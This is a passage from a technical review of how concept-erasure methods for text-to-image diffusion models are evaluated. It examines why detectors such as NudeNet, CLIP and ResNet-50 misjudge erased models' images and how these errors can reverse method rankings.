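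A longer list of labels and a higher threshold in *EBSG* could together produce both figures, but only if the two methods' images differ in a way that makes the longer list raise UCE's rate but add almost nothing for SAFREE. UCE's rate could have risen if, for instance, its images show many bare feet and bellies that NudeNet detects with high confidence.

**Implementation.** Each team also generated its own images, using its own random seeds, generator settings and configuration of each method. These choices change the images NudeNet scores, so they can raise one method's rate and lower another's. Grebe and colleagues tested the effect of one such choice in an ablation on FLUX.1 [dev]. They first gave each method the word "nudity" as the concept to erase, then repeated the test with "nudity naked erotic sexual". The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged.

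| Method | I2P, short phrase | I2P, long phrase | Ring-A-Bell, short phrase | Ring-A-Bell, long phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17.6 | 19.7 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.7 | 14.7 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| EraseFlow | 9.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

ESD and UCE are practically tied on the 931 I2P prompts with the short phrase, but UCE leads by five points, about 2.8 standard errors, with the long one. The long phrase also halves EraseFlow's rate on Ring-A-Bell, whereas repeated runs with the short phrase varied by only about 3.7 points. A results table would normally list the models under the same method names whichever phrase was used, so the choice of phrase is easy to overlook.

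Differences in implementation are probably the main reason for the contradiction over UCE and SAFREE, since they can move the two methods in opposite directions without any special assumptions about the images. The published percentages can't confirm this, because they don't separate the effects of implementation from those of labels, although they do rule out the threshold as the whole explanation and make prompt selection an unlikely one. Running both papers' detector settings on the same saved images would separate the two effects. Publishing NudeNet's raw output, with every label and confidence for every image, would make this easier, because anyone could then recompute the rates for any threshold and list of labels without generating new images.

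### First guess or first ten

Evaluations of artistic style involve a similar choice. A style classifier ranks the artists in its label set by how likely each one is to have painted a given image. An image counts as a Van Gogh under the top-1 rule only if he ranks first, and under the top-10 rule if he ranks anywhere in the first ten. The top-10 rate is therefore always at least as high as the top-1 rate.

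How much the top-10 rate exceeds the top-1 rate depends on what a method draws in place of the erased style. Suppose one method replaces Van Gogh's style with a similar painter's, while another usually produces photograph-like images but sometimes fails to erase the style at all. The detector might rank Van Gogh first for 2% of the first method's images and 8% of the second's, but place him in the top ten for 60% and 15%. The top-1 rule would then favour the first method, and the top-10 rule the second.

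The top-1 rule is closer to artists' complaint that people can use a model to imitate their work in particular. The top-10 rule can pick up traces of the style that the top-1 rule misses, but it also produces more false alarms. A classifier guessing at random among 100 artists would put Van Gogh in the top ten 10% of the time. The top-10 rule can also conflict with retention, because a model with only Van Gogh's style erased should still be able to imitate his contemporaries. Even the participants in Gandikota and colleagues' study found similar styles hard to tell apart.

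Rankings can depend on the scoring rule even when the metric doesn't use a classifier. Farashah and colleagues measure style erasure with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, and compare each erased model's images with the original model's. A large distance on prompts that name Van Gogh suggests strong erasure, and a small distance on prompts that name other artists suggests good retention. ESD beats UCE on Van Gogh prompts, 0.40 to 0.25. But Farashah and colleagues also compute a combined score by subtracting the distance for other artists, which is 0.26 for ESD and 0.05 for UCE. UCE leads on that score, 0.20 to 0.14.

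## Where classifiers go wrong on erased models' images

Even with a sensible threshold and list of labels, a detector can misread an image. Detectors learn mostly from clear examples, such as pictures of a nude person, a dressed person or a goldfish. Erased models often produce images that fall between such examples, like a body with a smear where the chest should be, or an animal with fur and four legs but no obvious species. The training data contains few images like these, so it does little to determine how the detector responds to them. A detector that works well on ordinary photographs may therefore be less reliable on erased models' images.

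The images also differ between methods because each method replaces the target with something different. In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, UCE maps "cat" to "animal", MACE maps it to "sky" and ESD maps it to an empty prompt. A classifier is much more likely to mistake an unspecified animal for a cat than to mistake the sky for one. This is one reason error rates differ between methods, which can reverse a ranking.

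### Classifiers that must pick a class

An ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 computes a score z for each of its 1,000 classes and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An ImageNet classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, and some class always comes first, even if the picture shows none of the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet has classes for tench and goldfish but none for carp, so the classifier has to assign a picture of a carp to some other class.

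After Xiang and colleagues erased the tench, the classifier often chose "tench" for fishing scenes, blurred objects and fish of no particular species. Many of ImageNet's tench photographs show an angler holding up the catch, so the classifier may have learned to associate the class with the whole scene. Xiang and colleagues showed example images instead of making a detailed numerical comparison. If they had relied on the classifier, a method that replaced the tench with another fish and kept the angler could have scored worse than one that drew something unrelated, although the first is closer to ideal erasure.

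The GIPHY celebrity detector also has to pick from a fixed list of names. Xiang and colleagues used VisualErase to erase Taylor Swift, then ran attacks to make the model generate her again. Her name was the detector's top choice for two of 50 images under Ring-A-Bell, two of 50 under P4D and four of 50 under UDA. The team printed all eight images and found no recognizable likeness of Swift in any.

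Random guessing would almost never produce Taylor Swift's name eight times in 150 images, so the detector was probably responding to something the erasure left in place. VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures in which an image editor replaces her face with an invented one. The editing prompt specifies the same hairstyle, pose, expression and lighting, and any of these might make her the closest match on the list.

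STEREO scored 0% on all three attacks, so it beats VisualErase if the detector is right about those eight images and ties with it if all eight are false alarms. Xiang and colleagues reported the uncorrected rates, but their reading of the images favours their own method, so a check by people outside the team would be more convincing.

A classifier that must pick one class can also miss a target that is in the picture, because another class may score higher. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-50 on images from unedited Stable Diffusion. It recognised only 75.8% of the churches and 70.2% of the parachutes, with almost no false alarms. ImageNet has a separate class for monasteries, which may account for some of the missed churches. Gandikota and colleagues reported a similar recognition rate for churches, 73.8%, for their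 unedited model, so that model may have drawn a church nearly every time. If ResNet-50 misses a quarter of the churches before erasure, it probably misses some afterwards too, and each miss counts as a success for the erasure method.

### Hand labels for erased models' images

Some classifiers can return several objects or none, which removes the forced choice but doesn't make them reliable. Wei and colleagues tested three of these before choosing one for their benchmark. They erased four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) with MACE, UCE and ESD, and randomly sampled 50 images for each combination of method and object. They labelled the objects in all 600 images by hand, using COCO's categories. For comparison, they generated 50 images per object with the original Stable Diffusion v1.4.

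The three classifiers work in different ways:

- ML-Decoder is a network trained on COCO's categories that can assign several labels to one image.
- ShareGPT4V is a vision-language model that writes a long caption, from which Wei and colleagues extract the names of objects.
- CLIP counts an object as present if the similarity between the image and the object's name reaches 0.265.

Wei and colleagues scored each image with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that the classifier and the person have in common by the number that either of them used:

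J = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|

An index of 1 means the two sets of labels are identical, and 0 means they share no labels. The table gives the averages.

| Classifier | Original SD v1.4 | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.653 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.395 | 0.354 | 0.355 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.519 | 0.488 | 0.515 |

All three classifiers were nearly perfect on the original model's images but much worse on the erased models'. ShareGPT4V went from best to worst, so a team that validated its classifier only on ordinary images would have picked the wrong one. Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder.

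Some of the drop may be due to the prompts rather than to erasure. The original model's images came only from prompts that name the object, while the erased models' images also came from prompts that describe it indirectly. Indirect prompts may well produce busier scenes, which are harder to label completely. A fairer comparison would have used the same prompts for both.

The differences between methods matter more for rankings, and they are small. ML-Decoder's index is 0.045 higher for ESD than for UCE, with MACE in between. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 across images, which is typical for scores like these, the difference between two averages of 200 images has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. All three classifiers did best on ESD's images, which hints at a real difference, but whether MACE's or UCE's images are harder depends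 on the classifier.

The Jaccard index also can't show which method benefits from the errors, because it combines misses with false alarms and counts every object equally. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the erased object is a backpack, but the image still shows a person with a backpack and a handbag. ShareGPT4V labels a backpack and a cell phone, which gives an index of 0.25. CLIP labels a handbag, a suitcase, a book and a person, which gives 0.40. CLIP scores higher even though it misses the backpack and would therefore count the erasure as successful.

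In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier that misses the target concept raises a method's erasing ability score, while missing another object that the prompt asked for lowers its retaining ability score. If the target still appears in 20% of a method's images, the model generates other objects correctly 90% of the time, and the classifier detects 70% of the objects present with no false positives, then the method's erasing ability would be measured as 86% instead of 80%, and its retaining ability as 63% instead of 90%. A classifier that misses more objects in one method's images can therefore make that method appear to erase the target more thoroughly, and damage other concepts more, than it does.

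### Nudity that NudeNet misses

NudeNet can leave an image unflagged, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it flagged far too few nude images. They tested it on NudeNet's own dataset, pictures from LAION (the web collection behind Stable Diffusion) and images they generated with unedited Stable Diffusion. Among the generated images, NudeNet flagged 56.9% of the nude ones and about 0.2% of the clean ones, or roughly ten out of 4,000. Q16 flagged only 5.8% of the generated nude images.

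The generated images seem to have been labeled according to their prompts, so some apparent misses could be pictures in which Stable Diffusion drew a clothed person despite the word "nude". Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in a manual review of 300 images from each source, chosen because the nudity in them was easy to recognize. They compared NudeNet's output with what they could see for six labels: exposed buttocks, anuses, female breasts, male breasts, female genitals and male genitals. This gave 1,800 yes-or-no decisions per source. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

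| Source of the 300 nude images | Images with nothing detected | Missed labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own dataset | 96 (32.0%) | 379 (21.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| LAION | 126 (42.0%) | 446 (24.8%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 80 (26.7%) | 215 (11.9%) | 13 (0.7%) |

The first column matters for a flag rate, because an image counts as nude if NudeNet detects any of the body parts. Even by that lenient standard, NudeNet missed more than a quarter of the generated images, although Liu and colleagues had chosen them to be easy.

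The rate of missed labels understates how often NudeNet misses a visible body part, since most of the 1,800 decisions concern parts that aren't in the picture. If the generated images showed two of the six parts on average, NudeNet missed 215 of 600 visible parts, or 36%. The rate of false labels covers only wrong labels on nude people, so it doesn't measure how often NudeNet flags someone who is dressed.

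Liu and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to differences between their training images and the test images. This explanation fits the results for Q16 and ResNet-50. Q16 detected 38.7% of the nude images in NudeNet's dataset, 23.3% of those from LAION and 5.8% of the generated ones. ResNet-50 recognized 98.0% of the parachutes in ImageNet's own images, 83.5% in LAION's and 70.2% in generated images. But the explanation doesn't fit NudeNet, which did slightly better on generated images than on its own dataset. NudeNet apparently misses a lot of nudity in images from any source.

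All the generated images in these tests came from the unedited model, so NudeNet's sensitivity may be different on erased models' images. Any nudity that survives erasure may be partial, distorted or small, and NudeNet could miss more of it.

The same doubt applies to the replacement that Liu and colleagues propose, a classifier called MultClf, which they made by training new output layers on top of a frozen CLIP model. It caught 99.0% of the generated nude images. However, its training and test images came from the same three sources, and again the generated ones all came from the unedited model. (A team with its own classifier to offer also has a reason to emphasize the faults of existing ones.)

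### Clothed people that NudeNet flags

Farashah and colleagues had the opposite problem when they applied their method, TEA, to FLUX.1 [dev]. After erasure, NudeNet still flagged 48.1% of the images from Ring-A-Bell prompts. The flagged examples they examined showed clothed people, with detections on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. They then ran LlavaGuard on the same images and counted only those it rated unsafe for nudity or sexual content. The table gives the percentage of images flagged.

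| Prompts | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Original FLUX.1 [dev] | 67.90 | 11.50 |
| MMA | TEA | 12.20 | 0.30 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Original FLUX.1 [dev] | 72.15 | 46.84 |
| Ring-A-Bell | TEA | 48.10 | 16.46 |
| P4D | Original FLUX.1 [dev] | 58.68 | 20.66 |
| P4D | TEA | 13.22 | 0.83 |

Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin make a body-part detector more likely to fire. The gap could also reflect a stricter definition of unsafe content. The original model's rates on MMA prompts roughly indicate how large a gap detector error would have to explain if it were the only cause.

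LlavaGuard and NudeNet probably disagree on the original model's MMA images because many of these images show a lot of skin but no explicit nudity, and the two evaluators differ on how much exposure to flag. If they measured the same thing, one of them would have to be very inaccurate. If NudeNet were always right, LlavaGuard would be catching at most 17% of the nude images. If LlavaGuard were always right, 88.5% of the images would be clean, and NudeNet would be flagging at least 64% of those, yet it flagged only about 0.2% of the clean generated images in Liu and colleagues' test.

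NudeNet is wrong under any definition of nudity when it labels a clothed chest as an exposed breast. But when it labels a bare midriff as an exposed belly, the detection is correct, and the image counts as a failure only if the researchers included bellies in their list of nudity labels. Farashah and colleagues call the detections in their examples false positives without separating these two cases.

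Their explanation fits the change after erasure. On MMA prompts, LlavaGuard's rate is 17% of NudeNet's for the original model but only 2% for TEA. On P4D prompts, it drops from 35% to 6%. If LlavaGuard caught a fixed share of the nudity that NudeNet catches, these percentages would stay the same. The drop suggests that TEA removes most of the explicit nudity and leaves pictures of people with some bare skin, but it could also mean that LlavaGuard is worse at recognizing the partial nudity that remains. On Ring-A-Bell, LlavaGuard still flags 13 of 79 images, so detector error alone doesn't explain the failures there.

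TEA looks better under LlavaGuard, with reductions of 97%, 65% and 96% on the three sets of prompts, than under NudeNet, with 82%, 33% and 77%. Farashah and colleagues didn't publish LlavaGuard rates for DES, the rival method in their FLUX comparison. Under NudeNet, TEA leads DES by only 0.8 points on MMA (12.2% against 13.0%) but by 17.7 points on Ring-A-Bell (48.1% against 65.8%). If DES's images also show mostly clothed people, its rates would fall under LlavaGuard too, and the order on MMA could easily change.

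### Blur, armour and puppets

VisualErase's images trigger the most varied false alarms. Under the UDA attack, NudeNet flagged 36 of the 118 cases, while Xiang and colleagues' combined rule flagged none. The team printed eight examples to illustrate the main causes, which include censor-like blur, male torsos, covered people, abstract textures that resemble bodies, unrelated objects, armour and puppets.

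These examples again include both classifier errors and images whose label depends on how nudity is defined. A male torso or a blurred nude could count as an erasure failure under a broader definition, but a suit of armour couldn't. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 cases belong to each group, so we can't tell how far a broader definition would raise VisualErase's rate above zero.

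Xiang and colleagues note that VisualErase sometimes draws clothing over exposed areas and sometimes hides them with a localized blur. A method that always drew clothing would give NudeNet fewer blurred areas to mistake for nudity, so NudeNet's false-alarm rate probably differs between methods.

NudeNet's false-alarm rate also differs between prompts. On ordinary nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged only 1.7% of VisualErase's images, so nearly all of the 36 cases must come from the attack's outputs. If the combined rule classifies them correctly, NudeNet's false-alarm rate on those outputs is around 30%, compared with about 0.2% on Liu and colleagues' clean images. The two teams may have used different thresholds, but the clean images were also much easier, since they came from prompts like "a girl playing by the lake". Specificity measured on ordinary pictures of dressed people is therefore of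 little use for correcting a rate measured under attack.

The combined rule also makes mistakes. On the 83 images Xiang and colleagues labelled to set its thresholds, it passed all 64 clean ones but missed four of the 19 that showed explicit nudity, a sensitivity of 78.9%. They accepted these misses because they wanted every flagged image to be a definite failure. If the rule is equally sensitive on VisualErase's images, it has only about a 4% chance of missing both of two nude images, so the 36 cases probably include no more than one or two real failures.

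That estimate may be optimistic. A sensitivity based on 19 images is uncertain, and the team chose the thresholds on the same images it used to measure the rule's accuracy. The 83 labels are also only the "determinate" ones, which implies the team left out images it couldn't classify. Those are likely to include the images of blurred and half-hidden bodies on which evaluators disagree most.

### Why misses are harder to find

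False alarms make a safe model look unsafe, which may waste a developer's time or lower a method's ranking. Misses make a model look safer than it is, so a developer may release one that exceeds their limit. In the manual review of generated images, NudeNet caught 73.3% of the images that showed nudity. At that rate, a model that shows nudity in 6% of its images would have a flag rate of 4.4%, not counting false alarms, and a developer with a limit of 5% would release it.

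Researchers have more reason to look for false alarms than for misses. Farashah and colleagues examined TEA images that NudeNet had flagged, and Xiang and colleagues examined VisualErase images that detectors had flagged. These checks are useful, but they can only lower the reported rate. Finding misses means examining images that the detector passed, and a team proposing a method has little to gain from that.

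Running a second evaluator on every image can catch some of the first one's misses. LlavaGuard may have flagged some of the FLUX images that NudeNet passed, but the two overall rates don't show how many. A table with the number of images flagged by both evaluators, by each one alone and by neither would show this without running either evaluator again. It still wouldn't show nudity that both evaluators miss.

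Hand-labelling a random sample avoids that problem but takes a lot of work for a well-erased model. If 2% of its images show nudity, a sample of 200 contains about four nude images, far too few to estimate the detector's sensitivity. Finding 100 would mean labelling about 5,000 images for each method. Labelling only the images with detections just below the threshold would save time but miss pictures like the 80 in the manual review in which NudeNet found nothing.

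## CLIP-based scores compared with classifiers and people

Most detectors cover a fixed list of concepts, but CLIP can compare an image with any text. It is therefore often used for artistic styles, celebrities and fictional characters, where good detectors are scarce. However, papers use names such as "CLIP score", "CLIP" and "CS" for scores that measure different things.

| What CLIP compares | Better result | Intended meaning |
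|---|---|---|
| An image and the ordinary caption that produced it | Higher similarity | Retention |
| An image and a prompt that names the erased concept | Lower similarity | Erasure |
| An image and several labels, from which CLIP picks the closest | Fewer images labelled as the target | Erasure |

Confusing these uses can make evaluators seem to contradict each other. Farashah and colleagues list CLIP scores next to attack success rates for 11 methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. SPM, which adds small trained modules to the model, has the best CLIP score, 31.36, and the worst attack success rate, 82.84%. SalUn has the worst CLIP score, 28.80, and an attack success rate of 4.03%. A reader who mistook the CLIP scores for a measure of erasure might conclude that CLIP and NudeNet disagree about both methods.

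The CLIP scores come from 5,000 harmless COCO captions, and the attack success rates come from prompts designed to produce nudity. SPM's CLIP score is close to the unedited model's 31.45 because SPM changes the model very little, which is probably also why most attacks on it succeed. In 35 of the 55 pairs of methods, the one with the better CLIP score has the worse attack success rate. This is a trade-off between retention and erasure, in which an unedited model would rank first on CLIP score and last on attack success rate.

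The two columns are still useful together. SLD, in its strong setting, does worse on both captions (30.01) and attacks (82.30%) than GLoCE, which adds a small module for each erased concept and scores 30.16 and 3.10%.

### Damage that ordinary captions miss

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, found that scores on ordinary captions barely separated the methods they tested. They compared 11 methods on 18 concepts with an evaluation they call EraseEval. To measure retention, they divided each erased model's CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions by the original model's:

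normalised CLIP score = min(1, erased model's score / original model's score)

For image quality, they replaced FID with CMMD, which measures the distance between the CLIP embeddings of generated images and those of a reference set. Its normalised value is 1 if CMMD is no worse than the original model's and 0 if it has at least doubled. They prefer CMMD partly because it is stable with few images, whereas FID is not. For example, Farashah and colleagues' own erased model has an FID of 13.96 on 5,000 captions and 46.50 on 1,000, while its CLIP score is almost the same on both (30.72 and 30.65).

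On object erasure, 10 of the 11 methods had normalised CLIP scores between 0.964 and 1, while SDD, a fine-tuning method, scored 0.365. On normalised CMMD, nine methods scored between 0.945 and 0.999, SPM scored 0.811 and SDD scored 0. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that CLIP scores and FID-type measures do not effectively differentiate the methods, although CMMD clearly separates SPM from the nine highest-scoring methods.

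They also conclude that every method except SDD has a minimal effect on other concepts. But if the measure is too coarse to tell methods apart, these same near-perfect scores are weak evidence that none of them did damage.

A harsher test suggests that CLIP scores on captions reveal general damage but miss narrow damage. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one after another. They then prompted each model for those celebrities, 100 others it should still be able to draw, and the scenes in 1,000 COCO captions. They asked a VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, to name the person in each celebrity image.

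| Model | CLIP, erased celebrities | CLIP, kept celebrities | CLIP, COCO captions | Recognised, erased (%) | Recognised, kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD v1.4 | 30.95 | 31.66 | 26.52 | 88.0 | 70.6 |
| CEASE | 21.54 | 31.59 | 26.24 | 3.5 | 65.9 |
| SPEED | 18.38 | 30.28 | 22.14 | 0.3 | 54.4 |
| ESD | 21.64 | 21.31 | 21.96 | 23.0 | 12.9 |
| Sculpting Memory | 16.84 | 17.31 | 25.26 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
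| ConAbl | 15.79 | 15.85 | 24.26 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECE | 16.51 | 16.27 | 16.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CUIG-GradProj | 15.28 | 15.03 | 14.15 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UCE | 13.55 | 14.10 | 13.15 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CEASE is the team's own method and, like Sculpting Memory and CUIG-GradProj, is meant for repeated erasure. SPEED edits weights directly, and ConAbl (Ablating Concepts) is an early fine-tuning method. SPEED, ConAbl, ESD, RECE and UCE are not meant for repeated erasure, so these results are weak evidence of how well those five erase a single concept.

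Sculpting Memory retained 95% of the original model's CLIP score on COCO captions, but the judge's recognition rate for the celebrities meant to be preserved fell from 70.6% to 0.3%. COCO captions describe everyday scenes and rarely name anyone, so a model can become unable to generate a recognizable image of any celebrity while its CLIP score on these captions drops only slightly.

UCE's images had collapsed into noise, yet it still had about half the original model's score on COCO captions. A normalised CLIP score of 0.9 may therefore be worse than it looks, because the practical scale runs from about 0.5 to 1 with this version of CLIP. (SDD's 0.365 came from a different version.)

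### Similarity to the erased concept's prompt

UCE has the lowest target-prompt similarity on the celebrity prompts because its images are noise, which doesn't resemble anything in the prompt. By the usual reading of this metric, UCE erased the celebrities best.

For six of the eight erased models in the table, the scores on erased and kept celebrities differ by less than 0.6 points. In 26 of the 28 pairs of methods, the method with the lower score on erased celebrities also has the lower score on kept ones. In this test, similarity to the target prompt therefore mostly ranks methods by how much damage they did overall.

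When the images haven't collapsed, two methods can have similar scores even though one leaves the erased celebrity recognisable much more often. ESD and CEASE score 21.64 and 21.54 on erased celebrities, but the judge recognised the celebrity in 23.0% of ESD's images and 3.5% of CEASE's. CEASE replaces each celebrity with a generic person. ESD's average probably comes from some recognisable celebrities and many degraded images, since its scores on kept celebrities and COCO captions are also low.

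CEASE's result also suggests roughly what a successful erasure should score. If a coherent portrait of somebody else scores about 21.5, a lower score probably means that the image is damaged or shows something unrelated, not that the erasure is more complete. The score can't distinguish those two cases either. RECE's images were black or noise and scored 16.51, while ConAbl's still showed distorted figures and scored 15.79.

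Part of a CLIP score comes from prompt words unrelated to the target. CLIP turns the whole prompt into one embedding, so a photograph of sunflowers still matches much of "Sunflowers by Van Gogh" without the style. A method that also removes the flowers can therefore score lower than one that removes only the style. None of the studies cited here measures the size of this effect, but it would help explain why CEASE's generic portraits score well above noise.

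Among models that still produce coherent images, target-prompt scores often differ by only a few points. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model than v1.4. Their method, SPACE, which sets most of the cross-attention weights to zero, had the strongest effect, lowering the score on Van Gogh prompts from 33.81 to 30.00. But the unedited model's scores on six styles ranged from 32.49 for Hokusai to 36.20 for watercolour, so the choice of style affected the score about as much as the strongest erasure did.

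SPACE lowered the score on Picasso prompts, which the edit was supposed to leave alone, more than the score on Van Gogh prompts. The Picasso score fell from 34.06 to 27.85. When Novello and Tonello used CLIP as a classifier, its accuracy fell from 100% on both sets of prompts to 72% on Van Gogh and 58% on Picasso. Novello and Tonello nevertheless describe SPACE as having the best trade-off between erasure and preservation, and the Van Gogh results alone give no reason to doubt that.

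Stable Diffusion v1.4 encodes its prompts with the text encoder from one version of CLIP. If researchers score images with the same version, the generator and the evaluator may share mistaken associations between words and images. For example, if the encoder represents an artist's name mainly as "bright colours", the generator would tend to produce bright colours when given the name, and CLIP would tend to score those images as good matches for the artist's style. For this reason, Fuchi and Takagi computed their CLIP scores with EVA02 CLIP, a separately trained model. They didn't repeat the test with the original encoder, so the size of the effect is unknown.

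### CLIP as a classifier

When researchers use CLIP as a classifier, they compare the image with several labels and keep the closest one:

predicted label = the label k with the largest cos(image embedding, text embedding of k)

Choosing the label with the highest CLIP similarity solves part of the problem with damage. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "a painting by Van Gogh" and 0.27 to "a painting by Monet". If damage lowers both by 0.08, the CLIP score drops sharply, but the predicted label is still Van Gogh. Words that appear in every label also matter less, because they raise all the similarities.

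The same images can therefore produce different rankings under CLIP score and CLIP accuracy. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both metrics for its own method, ErasePro, and two others. AC is the method listed above as ConAbl. Lower values mean better erasure in every column.

| Model | Objects, score | Objects, accuracy (%) | Styles, score | Styles, accuracy (%) | Nudity, score | Nudity, accuracy (%) |
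|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD v1.4 | 0.775 | 98.8 | 0.795 | 81 | 0.815 | 100 |
| UCE | 0.657 | 14.8 | 0.672 | 0 | 0.789 | 99 |
| AC | 0.688 | 28.7 | 0.681 | 0 | 0.738 | 64 |
| ErasePro | 0.667 | 0.0 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.721 | 0 |

On objects, UCE scores slightly better than ErasePro, but CLIP classified 14.8% of UCE's images as the target and none of ErasePro's. With 200 images for each of six concepts, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. On nudity, ErasePro leads AC by only 0.017 on score but by 64 percentage points on accuracy. On styles, all three methods have an accuracy of 0%, so accuracy can't rank them.

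Accuracy depends on which other labels CLIP can choose. Chen, Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for ESD, which has no replacement concept. This suggests that CLIP had to choose between the target and its replacement. This test suits ErasePro, which forces the target's features to match the replacement's. For nudity, the replacement was "clothed", so a method that drew an empty room could score worse than one that drew a dressed person, even though neither image shows nudity.

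The reversal between score and accuracy can also occur with a longer list of labels. After Wu and colleagues erased 100 objects and characters in sequence, ESD had a better (lower) CLIP score than CEASE on the erased concepts, 20.08 against 21.08. But when CLIP classified the images using 200 labels, it was correct for 28.9% of ESD's images and only 11.8% of CEASE's.

Some reversals are too small to matter. On Van Gogh prompts, Novello and Tonello found SPEED ahead of UCE on CLIP score (33.49 against 33.56) but behind on accuracy (92% against 86%), where lower is better on both. Their accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 images per style, so the accuracy gap would be only three images. CLIP also shares the forced-choice problem of an ImageNet classifier. Using hand labels, Wei and colleagues found that CLIP was less reliable than a dedicated object classifier on images from erased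 models, even without a forced choice.

### How to tell whether a style is gone

Style is the hardest case because there is no object or body part to look for. A painting of a wheat field can lose its swirling brushwork and keep Van Gogh's colours, and people may disagree about whether it still looks like his work.

Many papers avoid this question by measuring how much the image has changed. Farashah and colleagues report LPIPS distances, which compare an image-recognition network's internal responses to the original model's image and the erased model's. The distance should be large for Van Gogh prompts and small for other artists.

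| Generator | Method | Distance, Van Gogh | Distance, other artists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | ESD | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| SD v1.4 | AdvUnlearn | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SD v1.4 | TEA | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SD v1.4 | SAFREE | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| SD v1.4 | UCE | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| SD v1.4 | GLoCE | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| SD v1.4 | DES | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SD v3.5 | TEA | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
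| SD v3.5 | SAFREE | 0.41 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| SD v3.5 | DES | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAFREE changed other artists' images even more than it changed images for Van Gogh prompts, so its high distance of 0.41 on the Van Gogh prompts is not enough to show strong erasure. Subtracting the distance for other artists from the distance for Van Gogh accounts for this general damage and gives SAFREE a negative score, which is worse than the zero an unedited model would get.

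The difference still can't show whether the style is gone. A method that turned every Van Gogh prompt into noise and left other artists alone would score very well, while one that removed only the brushwork and kept the composition might score poorly because most of the image would be unchanged. Farashah and colleagues interpret UCE's distance of 0.25 as weaker erasure than that of the training-based methods. They may be right, but a more precise edit could produce the same number.

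Wu and colleagues' test on 100 artistic styles shows that LPIPS can be badly misleading. They also rated the images with an aesthetic score, a model's estimate of visual quality from 1 to 10.

| Method | LPIPS, erased styles | CLIP score, erased styles | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.916 | 12.75 | 3.13 |
| CUIG-GradProj | 0.828 | 15.11 | 3.52 |
| UCE | 0.772 | 17.28 | 4.27 |
| SPEED | 0.736 | 14.94 | 5.07 |
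| ESD | 0.617 | 19.98 | 5.36 |
| Sculpting Memory | 0.601 | 21.43 | 5.49 |
| ConAbl | 0.577 | 20.27 | 5.52 |
| CEASE | 0.518 | 23.43 | 5.91 |

LPIPS and aesthetic score rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. The method whose images were furthest from the originals, supposedly the strongest erasure, also had the lowest aesthetic score. CLIP score agrees with LPIPS on 25 of the 28 pairs of methods, but this doesn't confirm the LPIPS ranking, because image damage shifts both measures in the same direction. None of the three metrics directly measures whether the styles are still recognisable, so the table can't show whether CEASE, the team's own method, erased them well.

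For prompts that describe the target without naming it, Fuchi and Takagi's EraseEval gives a higher value to images that resemble the original model's, provided its automatic checks no longer find the target. Fuchi and Takagi reason that a precise erasure should change only the target. A method that removed the style but kept the composition would do well on EraseEval's measure and badly on LPIPS distance, which favors images that differ more from the original.

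CLIP results for style also vary widely between papers. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a CLIP accuracy of 0% for UCE, averaged over Van Gogh and three other artists, while Novello and Tonello report 86% for UCE on Van Gogh. The generator probably explains much of this gap, because the first team used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the second used Stable Diffusion XL. Novello and Tonello argue that direct edits work less well on the larger model, which has 340 million cross-attention weights of the kind UCE edits, compared with 19 million in v1.5. The two teams may also have given CLIP different labels to choose from.

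A classifier trained to recognise artists can also misjudge whether a style has been erased, though it seems a more direct test. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, trained a style classifier on real artworks from WikiArt. It correctly identified the style of 85.4% of real works but only 56.7% of images from a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on the same collection. Some of those errors may come from the generator, which doesn't always produce the requested style. But if the classifier misses 43% of images that do show the right style, a method that left the style untouched would appear to have removed it from 43% of its images.

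Zhang and colleagues built their own dataset to avoid this problem. They used a commercial photo-editing service to render photographs of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles. A classifier identified the style correctly in 98% of images from a generator fine-tuned on this dataset. The accuracy is higher because the styles are more uniform and easier to tell apart. This makes the dataset a cleaner test of whether a method can remove a style, but a weaker guide to whether people can still use a model to imitate a real painter.

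### The missing comparison with people

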